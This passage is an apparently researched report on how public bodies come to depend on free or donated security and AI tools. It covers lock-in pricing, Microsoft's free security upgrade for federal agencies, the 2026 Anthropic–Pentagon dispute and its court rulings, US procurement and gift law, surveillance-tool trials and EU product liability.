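A warning service also gets worse for the remaining members when others leave, because members supply many of the warnings. Suppose each member has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting a new attack on its first day. With 18,000 members, roughly the number MS-ISAC had before the change, somebody is almost certain to report it. With 1,000 members the chance is 63%, and with 200 it is 18%. So a county that pays the new fee may get fewer warnings than it did when membership was free.

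Google gave users of Perspective, its free service for scoring online comments, much more notice. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. A website sends in a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, meaning rude or unpleasant enough to drive people out of a discussion. Google announced that it would end the service after 2026 and would not help users move to a replacement. News sites and forums were the best-known users, but a council that invites comments on planning applications could have relied on it too.

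The council would lose its review threshold as well as the scoring. If it held back every comment scoring above 0.8 for a person to read, it couldn't use the same threshold with another tool, because a score of 0.8 from a different model means something else. To set a new one, it would need comments that people have already judged. If 2% of comments are abusive, finding 100 abusive ones means reading about 5,000, which takes around 14 hours at ten seconds each. That is manageable with a year's notice, and easier if the council has kept its moderators' past decisions.

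A hosted service can also change while it is still running. Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues reported in 2023 that Perspective gave different scores to the same texts after Google updated it, which made comparisons less reliable between AI models that researchers had scored at different times. A council using Perspective might have noticed only that its moderators had more text to review or less.

### Losing access in a political dispute

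A tool can disappear even if the donor and the staff who use it both want to keep it. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon cut off Claude for agencies that had no part in it. The government mostly paid for Claude, but some access was close to free. Anthropic offered it to the federal government for $1 in August 2025, and says it later put substantial resources into securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers".

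In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to drop those too. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days.

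Civilian agencies had much less time. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude immediately, and GSA suspended it on a platform that other agencies used. On 2 March, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, they would have done this before relying on the tool. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Agencies on the $1 terms were only about halfway through the year the price covered. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but by then many agencies had already cut access.

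The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, fared better at first. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, ruled out Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk, but described Mythos as a "national security moment" that could reshape cyber defence. A small agency that needed an ordinary version of Claude for its website would have been unlikely to get the same treatment.

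In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though one of its sources said the agency might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements. Mythos 5 was available again by late August. The order apparently didn't cover Opus 4.8, the older model that Anthropic's credits for states reportedly paid for, so states using those credits may have noticed no change.

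### Both sides' arguments in court

The Pentagon's case rested on a fear that applies to any tool a supplier controls. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits.

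Anthropic replied that it can't view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it, and that its two restrictions were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

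On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. She also found it hard to reconcile the alleged threat with the Pentagon's conduct, since Michael had written to Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the Pentagon's designation under one law and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

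A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, in a case about a separate designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quoted the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, saying that judges should not manage how the Pentagon gets AI during an active conflict.

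The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. As of November 2026, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own purchases while the wider bans remain blocked. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had already conceded in the California case that contractors could use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon.

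Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

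Whether a supplier can cut off an adopter of a free AI tool depends on where the model runs. Judge Lin accepted that Anthropic can't reach a copy installed on the Pentagon's systems. But the company can cut off customers who use a model on machines it controls, and in June it did so on the government's instructions. Usage credits normally pay for that kind of access, so an adopter that relies on them can lose the tool overnight because of a dispute it has no part in.

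### Keeping the software after the donor leaves

An open-source licence protects a tool's adopter much better against a donor's departure, because the adopter can keep its copy. But it doesn't help if the adopter's own government bans the tool. Federal agencies told to remove a supplier's products would have had to delete installed copies too.

The copy also gets worse with age unless somebody maintains it. Ingress NGINX, a free program that directs web traffic to the right part of a large system, was very widely used when its maintainers announced in November 2025 that they would stop maintaining it. For years only one or two people had developed it, in their own time. After March 2026 existing copies kept working, but nobody on the project would fix newly discovered flaws. Every adopter had the legal right to take over the code, but a small public body could not realistically do so and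 was better off moving to something else.

Safety tools can age faster than other software because what they look for keeps changing. A scanner needs a current list of known flaws, which other people maintain. The CVE programme, which gives each published flaw its reference number, came within a day of losing its federal funding in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract. If the programme had stopped, even an agency with a perfect copy of a scanner would have struggled to detect new flaws. A guard model has a milder form of the same weakness, because people invent new insults and new ways to get round the model.

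Adopters could share the work. At $50 an hour, a half-time engineer costs about $52,000 a year, which is too much for most towns to spend on one free tool. If 20 towns split the cost, each pays $2,600. They would need to agree on who employs the engineer and whose problems come first, which would be much easier while the donor was still there to train the engineer.

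## How a free period becomes a paid dependence

A donor can also start charging for a service that was free. If a town has had a free monitoring tool on its 500 office computers for a year, switching means removing it from every machine, installing another, rewriting the alert rules, retraining staff and having weaker protection for some weeks. Together, these make up the town's switching cost. If that cost is high enough, the town keeps the tool and pays for it. Economists call this lock-in.

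### How much a supplier can charge

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. In 2007 he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the field in *Coordination and Lock-In* and called the usual pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

Suppose a rival would charge r a year for a similar tool, switching would cost S, and the contract runs for T years. Staying at a yearly price p costs pT, and leaving costs rT + S. The adopter will therefore stay as long as p is no higher than

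r + S/T

Suppose an agency's free year is ending. A rival charges $1 million a year, switching would cost $1.5 million, and the current supplier offers a three-year contract. The supplier can charge up to $1.5 million a year before switching becomes cheaper. At that price, the agency pays $4.5 million over the four years, compared with $4 million if it had bought the rival's tool from the start, because the $1.5 million premium under the contract exceeds the $1 million it saved in the free year.

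An agency loses money when switching would cost more than the free period was worth, so this one would have needed 18 free months to break even. A longer contract only spreads the same $1.5 million premium over more years. But the supplier can charge the premium again at the next renewal unless leaving has become cheaper or a rival offers a discount to win the agency over. A second contract at the same price would bring the agency's total loss to $2 million.

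The formula gives a ceiling, and a supplier may well charge less, since it can't be sure what leaving would cost the agency and other customers will hear about a steep rise. The agency can also stop using any such tool. If the tool is worth $800,000 a year to the agency and removing it would cost $300,000, the agency will never pay more than $900,000 a year on a three-year contract. Even at that price it gains $500,000 overall, because it got $800,000 of value from the free year and loses only $300,000 on the contract. An agency that would never have bought the tool can therefore gain more from the gift than one that needed it.

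### Agreeing the later price in advance

Lock-in comes from using a tool, whether or not the first year was free. If the agency had bought a single year from the rival, it would have been just as stuck with the rival, and it would have missed the $1 million saving from the gift. But an agency that buys in the ordinary way can settle several years' prices while suppliers are still competing for its business, whereas one that accepts a gift often leaves the later price open.

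| Arrangement | First year | Each of the next three years | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the rival, all prices agreed at the start | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Buy one year from the rival, later price left open | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Accept the free year, later price left open | $0 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| The same, but switching costs only $0.6 million | $0 | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |
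| Accept the free year, with a cap of $1.1 million a year agreed at the start | $0 | $1.1 million | $3.3 million |

The agency can lower its switching cost by keeping its records in a format that other tools can read, or by leaving its old product installed during the free year. In this example, cutting the cost from $1.5 million to $0.6 million saves $900,000, which justifies spending a fair amount on these measures.

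### Whether competition gives the premium back

The standard reply is that suppliers will foresee the premium and compete for it. Suppose serving the agency costs any supplier $1 million a year. The winner spends $1 million on the free year and later collects $1.5 million from the premium, for a profit of $500,000. A competitor should then offer the free year plus $200,000 of installation help. Someone else will offer more, until the help is worth $500,000 and no profit is left. The agency still pays $4.5 million, but the $500,000 of help leaves it no worse off than if it had bought from the rival.

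Farrell and Klemperer accept that this can happen, and that competition for new customers can even be fiercer than ordinary competition, but they conclude that lock-in more often weakens competition. Some evidence supports this view. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then cut their prices. Shane Greenstein found that federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s tended to stay with their existing supplier, even after he allowed for the reasons they had originally chosen it.

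The reply looks even weaker for gifts to governments. A supplier that has already cut its price to zero can only add things like training or staff time, which may be worth less to the agency than they cost. Small suppliers can't afford to give away a year of service. According to Bell (2025), *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, filed a formal protest in August 2025 against the $1 offers of ChatGPT and Claude. The official who accepts the free year may also have left by the time the agency has to pay the premium.

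### The White House Offer

The best-documented case of a free security tool becoming a paid one is Microsoft's. In late 2024 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation that drew on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees.

In early 2021 many federal employees used a Microsoft licence called the G3. Microsoft's advanced security tools came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher. Its salespeople had tried for years to move agencies to the G5, but officials resisted because other companies already supplied some of the same protection. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers also used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents, and employees on the G3 didn't have the features that might have alerted them.

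Microsoft first offered a free one-year trial of a single tool, Advanced Audit, which helps detect and investigate attacks. Fewer agencies took it than the company had hoped. Later that spring a White House security adviser, Anne Neuberger, asked Microsoft for something larger to announce at a summit in August 2021. The administration wanted the security tools included in the licences that agencies already had. Microsoft wouldn't give them away permanently, so it offered them free for up to a year. At the summit its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Inside Microsoft, people called it the White House Offer.

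The services included consultants who would work inside the agencies, with government desks, phones and network access, to install the tools and train the staff. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers won't necessarily use a free product, because installing software and retraining people is so much trouble. Other former salespeople said the work was also meant to make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which defence customers would pay for the G5 once the offer ended.

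According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted, including all the military branches, began paying when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did too. The salespeople also expected the G5 to lead agencies to buy more of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which charges by use.

The free staff time was probably also the main reason it became harder to switch, since the free trial without consultants had been used much less.

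Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the G5 had made redundant. They internally called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen suppliers or more. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica their companies had lost federal business.

A hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff might pay $400 a year for each person's basic licence. Upgrading to a licence that costs 60% more would add $2.4 million a year. If the agency could then cancel other security products costing $1.5 million a year, the upgrade would cost a net $900,000 a year, which may be a fair price for better protection.

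The agency can let the free upgrade lapse while its old products are still running. Once it has cancelled them, it would have to buy and reinstall half a dozen products to leave Microsoft, probably with gaps in protection during the switch. If the agency kept the old products through the free year, the upgrade would save it no money, but it could compare the two sets of tools on its own machines and still let the upgrade lapse.

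### Stuck or satisfied

Microsoft says customers stayed because the tools worked. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said the company's only goal had been to meet an urgent government request, at significant cost to itself and with no guarantee that anyone would renew. Agencies were free to use other suppliers. He argued that a single bundle closes the gaps between products from different companies, and that the SolarWinds breach had shown agencies they were wrong to think they already had enough protection.

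The Defense Department said it had tested products from several suppliers and called the upgrade "crucial" to its security goals. It didn't name those suppliers to ProPublica. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said the department had no preference for Microsoft but "we knew it worked".

You would expect a high renewal rate whether customers are stuck or satisfied, so it doesn't show which they are. The price doesn't either, since ProPublica did not report that Microsoft charged more than its normal rate at renewal, though the model would allow it. Agencies agreed to a price they had refused for years, probably both because they had learned from a year's use what the tools were worth and because leaving had become too much trouble.

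An incident in 2023 supports Microsoft's position. The State Department used detailed logs to discover that Chinese hackers were reading its email, and at the time Microsoft included those logs only in its more expensive licences. It isn't clear whether the department had obtained its licence through the offer. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would give such logs to more customers at no extra charge, which is roughly what the White House had asked for in 2021.

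The evidence for lock-in comes mainly from Microsoft's former sales staff, most of whom spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for Trellix, one of the competitors that lost business. But they describe the same plan, and Microsoft confirmed the main terms of the offer. The likeliest reading is that agencies got a real improvement in security and lost the competition that would have told them whether someone else could supply it for less. (Lawyers also disagree about whether the offer was lawful.)

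Relying on one supplier also creates a security risk. If Microsoft provides both an agency's email and the tools that watch it for intruders, a single failure at Microsoft can affect both. Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt raised this objection with the Defense Department in 2024. Faehl denied that using Microsoft's products puts customers at greater risk. The next month Microsoft offered rural hospitals the private-sector equivalent of the G5, again free for a year.

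### From $1 to paying for use

Federal agencies accepted general AI assistants on much the same terms. In April 2025 GSA started OneGov, under which it negotiates one deal with a supplier for all agencies. That August OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and other companies followed, some at lower prices. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the assistants available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

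| Service | Promotional price | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 for a year | 40% off usage charges |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Promotional offer extended to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 for 18 months | Original 18 months still running |
| USAi (GSA) | Free | Platform fee plus usage charges |

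Claude cost almost nothing, but accounts differ on the exact price. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) puts it at $1 per user, while other accounts put it at $1 per agency.

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word, for both the text staff enter and the text the model produces. Neither company requires a minimum purchase. OpenAI's deal also includes its security service, Daybreak, at half price, according to Will (2026), *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

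Usage charges are hard to predict. An agency with 10,000 staff might have 9,500 who use $3 of tokens a month at list price and 500 who use $200. It would pay about $770,000 a year at OpenAI's discount and about $925,000 at Anthropic's. The heavy users account for 78% of the bill. If they double their use, perhaps because they start running AI agents that work for hours, the bill at OpenAI's discount rises to about $1.4 million.

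Forrester analyst Tracy Woo made the same point about heavy users in a blog post quoted in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). ProPublica noted in an April 2026 article comparing the AI deals with the White House Offer that GSA advises agencies to set usage limits. A percentage discount doesn't cap the price, because the supplier sets the list price.

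These are steep rises from $1, but they aren't good evidence of lock-in. Nobody expected a company to run its models for 3.4 million people for a dollar indefinitely, and a supplier that knew its customers were stuck would have little reason to offer discounts of 40% or 50%. Google could also have raised its price but has twice extended its offer instead (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Several strong suppliers are pursuing the same customers, and competition seems to be working fairly well so far.

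It also helps that GSA negotiated for all the agencies, because a single agency that already relies on a tool and faces a deadline has little bargaining power. GSA says OneGov's AI deals have saved $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. That figure is probably the gap between the list price and the promotional price. If so, it overstates what agencies saved, because few would have bought an assistant for every employee at full price.

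USAi is a useful comparison because its donor, GSA, had nothing to sell. GSA launched it in 2025 as a free, secure place for federal staff to try AI models. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that USAi began charging in September 2026. Computing costs money whoever provides it, so the end of a free period doesn't prove that the donor planned to trap users.

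An agency using credits for an AI security service should expect a similar change. If a state spends a $100,000 credit in six months, continuing at the same pace will cost $200,000 a year at list price, or $100,000 at half price. The state can calculate this cost before it starts and decide whether the work is worth the money.

### Habit as a switching cost

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, had criticised the White House Offer for locking agencies in, but she thinks the AI deals work differently. Agencies may not depend on any one assistant technically, she argues, but their staff build routines around it and won't want to give it up. FedScoop calls this "behavioral dependency". Tillipman told a webinar in August 2026 that she would weep if someone made her delete the Claude account that holds her own projects. FedScoop also cites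 a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved. If an agency withdraws a popular assistant, some staff may carry on with personal accounts, so the switching cost should also include the risk of a leak.

The US health department's experience gives her argument some support. It made Claude available to all staff in December 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On 19 October 2026, more than seven months after telling employees to identify alternatives, it gave notice that it intended to buy Claude without a competition, saying that no other tool could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, which several competing assistants also handle.

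The department's reasoning was partly circular, because it defined the requirement as continuing its existing use of Claude, which only Anthropic can supply. Tillipman called the notice an apparent admission of dependence, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). She said that if switching had become too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly. In the department's defence, the award is limited and meant to last only until it holds a competition, from which it plans to choose several suppliers.

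Another part of the same department, the Food and Drug Administration, did switch. It had been running its own chatbot, Elsa, on Claude, and began moving it to Google's Gemini after the president's order against Anthropic. Staff could presumably keep using Elsa while the model behind it changed. An agency that owns the interface its staff use will probably find it easier to change suppliers than one whose staff log in to the supplier's product. The same should hold for a guard model or scanner that reports into the agency's own alert system.

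The Transportation Department has shown that an agency can replace even its basic office software. It chose Google Workspace for its staff under a five-year, $89 million contract, which company executives said the OneGov discounts had made possible. According to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, GSA said the first users moved in about 22 days, with about 50,000 still to follow. But the discount also led to a five-year commitment, after which Google will be the incumbent.

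Mike Horton, who was the department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, expected suppliers to use low prices to get agencies to build their work around a product and then raise the price. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it had bought the licence at full price. She is right that the low price doesn't create those costs. But a price of $1 can persuade an agency to take them on for a product it would otherwise have turned down, and the agency can't recover that money if it stops using the product.

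### Tools that anyone can copy

An open-source licence limits what a supplier can charge later. Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, was open source from 1998. In 2005 Tenable, the company behind it, made the next version proprietary, complaining that hardly anyone outside the company had helped improve the scanning engine and that competitors were using the code. From 2008 organisations had to pay for up-to-date tests. Developers who objected had already copied the last open version and continued it as OpenVAS, which Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has used and supported.

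The rival's price in the formula was therefore close to zero for a Nessus user, apart from the staff time any scanner needs. If moving to OpenVAS would have cost an agency $60,000, Tenable could have charged it at most $20,000 a year on a three-year contract, unless the agency thought the paid version was a better scanner.

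## Procurement rules, data protection and liability when nothing is paid

The procurement rules an agency must follow when it pays Tenable for a scanner mostly don't apply when it downloads OpenVAS for free, because many of them apply only above a certain price. US federal officials can generally spend up to $15,000 without seeking rival offers, and the EU's main procurement law starts at €140,000 for central government purchases.

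### Checks that come with an invoice

Before a large purchase, officials write down what they need and compare suppliers. Security staff examine the product, and lawyers negotiate a warranty, hours of support and rules for handling data. Then whoever is responsible for the budget, often an elected council, approves the spending. The finance office enforces these steps by refusing to pay an invoice until the paperwork is complete.

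| A purchase usually brings | Open-source download | Free trial or usage credits |
|---|---|---|
| Competing offers | Not required | Rarely required until the agency starts paying |
| Security review | Often still required, but easy to skip | Often still required, but easy to skip |
| Warranty | Usually none | Usually none, or a low cap on liability |
| Support | Volunteers, or a separate paid contract | Often included until the offer ends |
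| Budget vote | None | None until the agency starts paying |

Some of these checks still apply to free tools, but governments can miss them in practice. US federal agencies must approve the security of the systems they run, whatever the systems cost. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a public body needs a written contract with any company that handles personal data on its behalf, even if it pays the company nothing. But a technician who installs a free monitoring tool sends nothing to the finance office, so the lawyers may never hear about it.

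An agency can also allow free bids in an ordinary competition. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Slovenian ministry had invited bids for access to a legal database and rejected one of €0. The court held that a deal in which the ministry gave nothing in return wasn't a public contract under EU law. But because the ministry had opened a competition, it couldn't reject the bid without first asking the bidder to explain the price, as with any suspiciously low bid. Asking the same question about a free scanner could reveal its second-year price before the agency installed it.

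### American rules on gifts to agencies

US federal agencies generally need a statute's permission to accept gifts of goods or services for their own use, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The rule protects Congress's control of the budget. An agency with $1 million from Congress and $400,000 of donated consulting would be running a bigger programme than Congress had approved. Some departments have a statute that lets them accept gifts.

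Software under a public licence seems to raise this problem less. An agency that downloads Inspect gets the same licence as everyone else, which looks much less like a donation to its budget than sending engineers to its offices does.

U.S. law also limits when federal agencies can accept free staff time. Under *31 U.S.C. § 1342*, federal employees may not accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. An agency might be able to use this exception while attackers are in a dam's control system, but probably not for weekly scans, because the exception does not cover the ordinary, continuing work of government.

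GAO explains that Congress wanted the ban to prevent volunteers from doing work for an agency and then claiming payment, which would put pressure on Congress to find the money. A 1928 ruling therefore held that services provided at no cost under a formal contract are not "voluntary", which suggests that a company's engineers could install a free tool under such a contract. GAO requires people who offer to work unpaid to sign an agreement in advance that they expect no payment and give up any future claim to it. Even then, nobody can waive a salary that a statute fixes for the job.

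David A. Wheeler (2012), a software specialist and not the philosopher quoted earlier, applied the same reasoning to open-source code. Contributors normally intend their work as a gift to everyone, so the government can use it without breaking the ban. Some agencies put this in writing. *…the hope that Congress will recognize a “moral obligation”…* quotes a contributor agreement in which programmers acknowledge that their code is free and that the government owes them nothing and need not promise to use it.

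These rules protect Congress from a donor who later asks to be paid for the gift itself, but not from one who gives away the first year and sells the second, because the charge for the second year is new and lawful. They apply only to the federal government and, for voluntary services, the District of Columbia. States and cities have their own rules, and many councils have to vote before accepting a large donation.

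Many free online services have terms that include an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses if someone sues it over what the user did. A federal official can't promise an unlimited sum that Congress hasn't approved. In 2012 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an official with authority to make contracts who accepts an open-ended indemnity online violates the Antideficiency Act, the law that contains the ban on voluntary services. This applies even when the service is free. GSA had already negotiated special terms with several social media companies to avoid the problem.

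### Was the White House Offer legal?

To fit its White House Offer, the free security upgrade that many agencies later paid for, into these rules, Microsoft told ProPublica that it had written gratuitous services agreements for its consultants' work. Microsoft's Steve Faehl said the company instead counted the upgraded licences as "a 100% discount" on agencies' existing contracts. He called this kind of investment common practice and said that contract staff on both sides had reviewed the deals.

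Only a company that already has a contract can use the discount route. A small rival with no federal customers has no price to discount, so it would need an agency with the power to accept gifts. The law therefore makes it easier for established suppliers to give their products away, even though their gifts are the most likely to keep competitors out.

James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, argued that the offer might break the rule on gratuities. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, bars government employees from accepting anything of value from a company that has or wants government business. Nagle compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year, hoping to sell it the cars. He said any contracting officer would refuse, because staff would get used to the cars and favour that maker afterwards.

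Nagle admitted that he knew of no precedent for his reading of the rule. Officials usually apply it to personal benefits such as meals and tickets, while the upgrades went to whole departments. His argument is therefore unlikely to succeed in court, though the bias he describes is real. A company that breaks the regulation can lose the right to government contracts, but Nagle thought this highly unlikely for a supplier as large as Microsoft. He added that individual employees on both sides of improper deals had been held to account.

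Tillipman also objected that the free services let the government bypass a competitive process, and she suggested restricting such services in IT. Eve Lyon, a lawyer who spent four decades as a federal procurement specialist, thought the written agreements might get Microsoft past the "laugh test" but that being technically legal didn't make the deals right. The Defense Department replied that it had followed acquisition law.

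Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor at Cleveland State University, raised a possibly more serious charge, that Microsoft might have illegally protected a monopoly by making its product "sticky" before competitors had a chance to bid. US law forbids a company with monopoly power to protect that power by shutting out rivals instead of competing on merit.

American courts are reluctant to punish low prices, since customers usually benefit from them. A plaintiff claiming predatory pricing normally has to show that the company charged less than its costs and was likely to recover the loss later through higher prices. Microsoft's offer fits the second requirement fairly well, since its managers were forecasting which customers would pay after the free year. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft charged less than its costs. The consultants cost it real money, but switching on features in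 software it had already written cost much less, and a court would have to decide whether to count the two costs together.

Microsoft said it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems. Faehl also said at first that the White House had reviewed the deal at Microsoft's request. Tim Wu, then a competition adviser to President Biden, denied this. He recalled a short call in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted to reassure the company's own lawyers. Wu said he had made clear that nobody in the White House could approve a deal on antitrust grounds. Microsoft then withdrew Faehl's statement and described the call as informal.

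ProPublica reported no ruling on any of these arguments. Later in November 2024, news outlets reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its security products.

### Free tools that avoided public scrutiny

Legal trouble over free tools is easiest to find in surveillance and office software. These aren't safety tools, and a face-recognition app threatens privacy far more than a code scanner does, but they reached public bodies through the same kinds of free offer as safety tools.

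Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media so that police could upload a picture of a stranger and look for matches. The company spread its app partly by offering individual officers free trials before their departments had bought anything. Some Swedish police employees used the app without authorisation. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because the force hadn't assessed the privacy risks or done enough to stop unlawful use. It also ordered the force to train its staff, to tell the people whose data it had sent to Clearview where secrecy rules allowed, and to do what it could to get that data deleted.

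The police force paid for a decision that a few employees had made. A town could be in a similar position if a technician tested a free AI security service by uploading a server log containing residents' names and addresses.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, began giving New Orleans its software in 2012 as a philanthropic project. Police used it to map connections between people and identify those likely to be involved in gang violence. Because the city paid nothing, the arrangement never went through public bidding. The Verge revealed it in February 2018, and key members of the city council told the publication they had known nothing about it. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks. Defence lawyers then tried to find out whether the software had played a part in their clients' prosecutions. A free tool that produces evidence can cause unforeseen legal problems years after a city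 accepts it.

Many Danish schools give pupils Google's Chromebooks, which cost money, and its education software, whose basic version is free to schools. The free version led to a data protection problem in the municipality of Helsingør. After a parent complained about an account that his child's school had created, the Danish data protection regulator investigated the municipality and, in July 2022, banned it from using the products to process personal data. The regulator found that Helsingør hadn't properly assessed the risks, and that its agreement with Google allowed data to go to countries outside the EU for technical support without the required protection. The regulator suspended the ban that September to give the municipality time to comply.

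In January 2024 the regulator widened the case to 53 municipalities and told them they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of Google's own purposes, such as developing new features. Donors of safety tools may well want residents' messages for the same reason, because a guard model improves with examples of messages it misjudged.

Lipton and Hamid (2026) collected American cases in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In many places, police can run a free trial without approval from outside the department. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, but kept using it when the company supplied it free. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of a contract for number-plate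 cameras in May 2025, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

Donors can also pay a third party. A billionaire gave $9.4 million for a police surveillance centre in San Francisco. In Atlanta, campaigners had to sue before a court ruled that a private police foundation must release records of some of its purchases for the police. Sumner, in Washington state, used a $50,000 grant to pay for the first year of a camera system that then cost the city about $39,000 a year.

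EFF, which campaigns against police surveillance, recommends refusing free tools. Some of its cases involve federal grants, which are public money and usually leave a paper trail, so the cases don't all show the same failure. The Denver case is the most troubling for gifts of any kind. A budget vote is one of the few points at which elected members can stop a project, and it can't do so if the supplier is willing to continue without the money.

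### Who answers for a defect in the EU

Suppose a city's housing chatbot gives a tenant dangerous instructions for relighting a gas boiler, which a guard model should have blocked, and the tenant is burned following them. Until now, it was unclear in much of Europe whether software counted as a product for which the maker was liable without proof of carelessness.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers liability for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software used over the internet. It applies to free products if the donor supplied them in the course of a commercial activity, such as a sponsoring campaign. If a tool's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take into account its failure to do so. A tool that misses a message isn't automatically defective, because the test is how much safety the public is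 entitled to expect. But a donor can't avoid liability just by providing a long list of warnings.

Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The exemption protects the donor but not a company that builds the software into a commercial product. That company is liable for the free component as well as its own work.

| How the city got the guard model | Who might owe the tenant compensation under the directive |
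|---|---|
| Volunteers published it, and the city built it into its own chatbot | Not the volunteers; possibly the city |
| Volunteers published it, and a company put it in a chatbot it sold to the city | The company |
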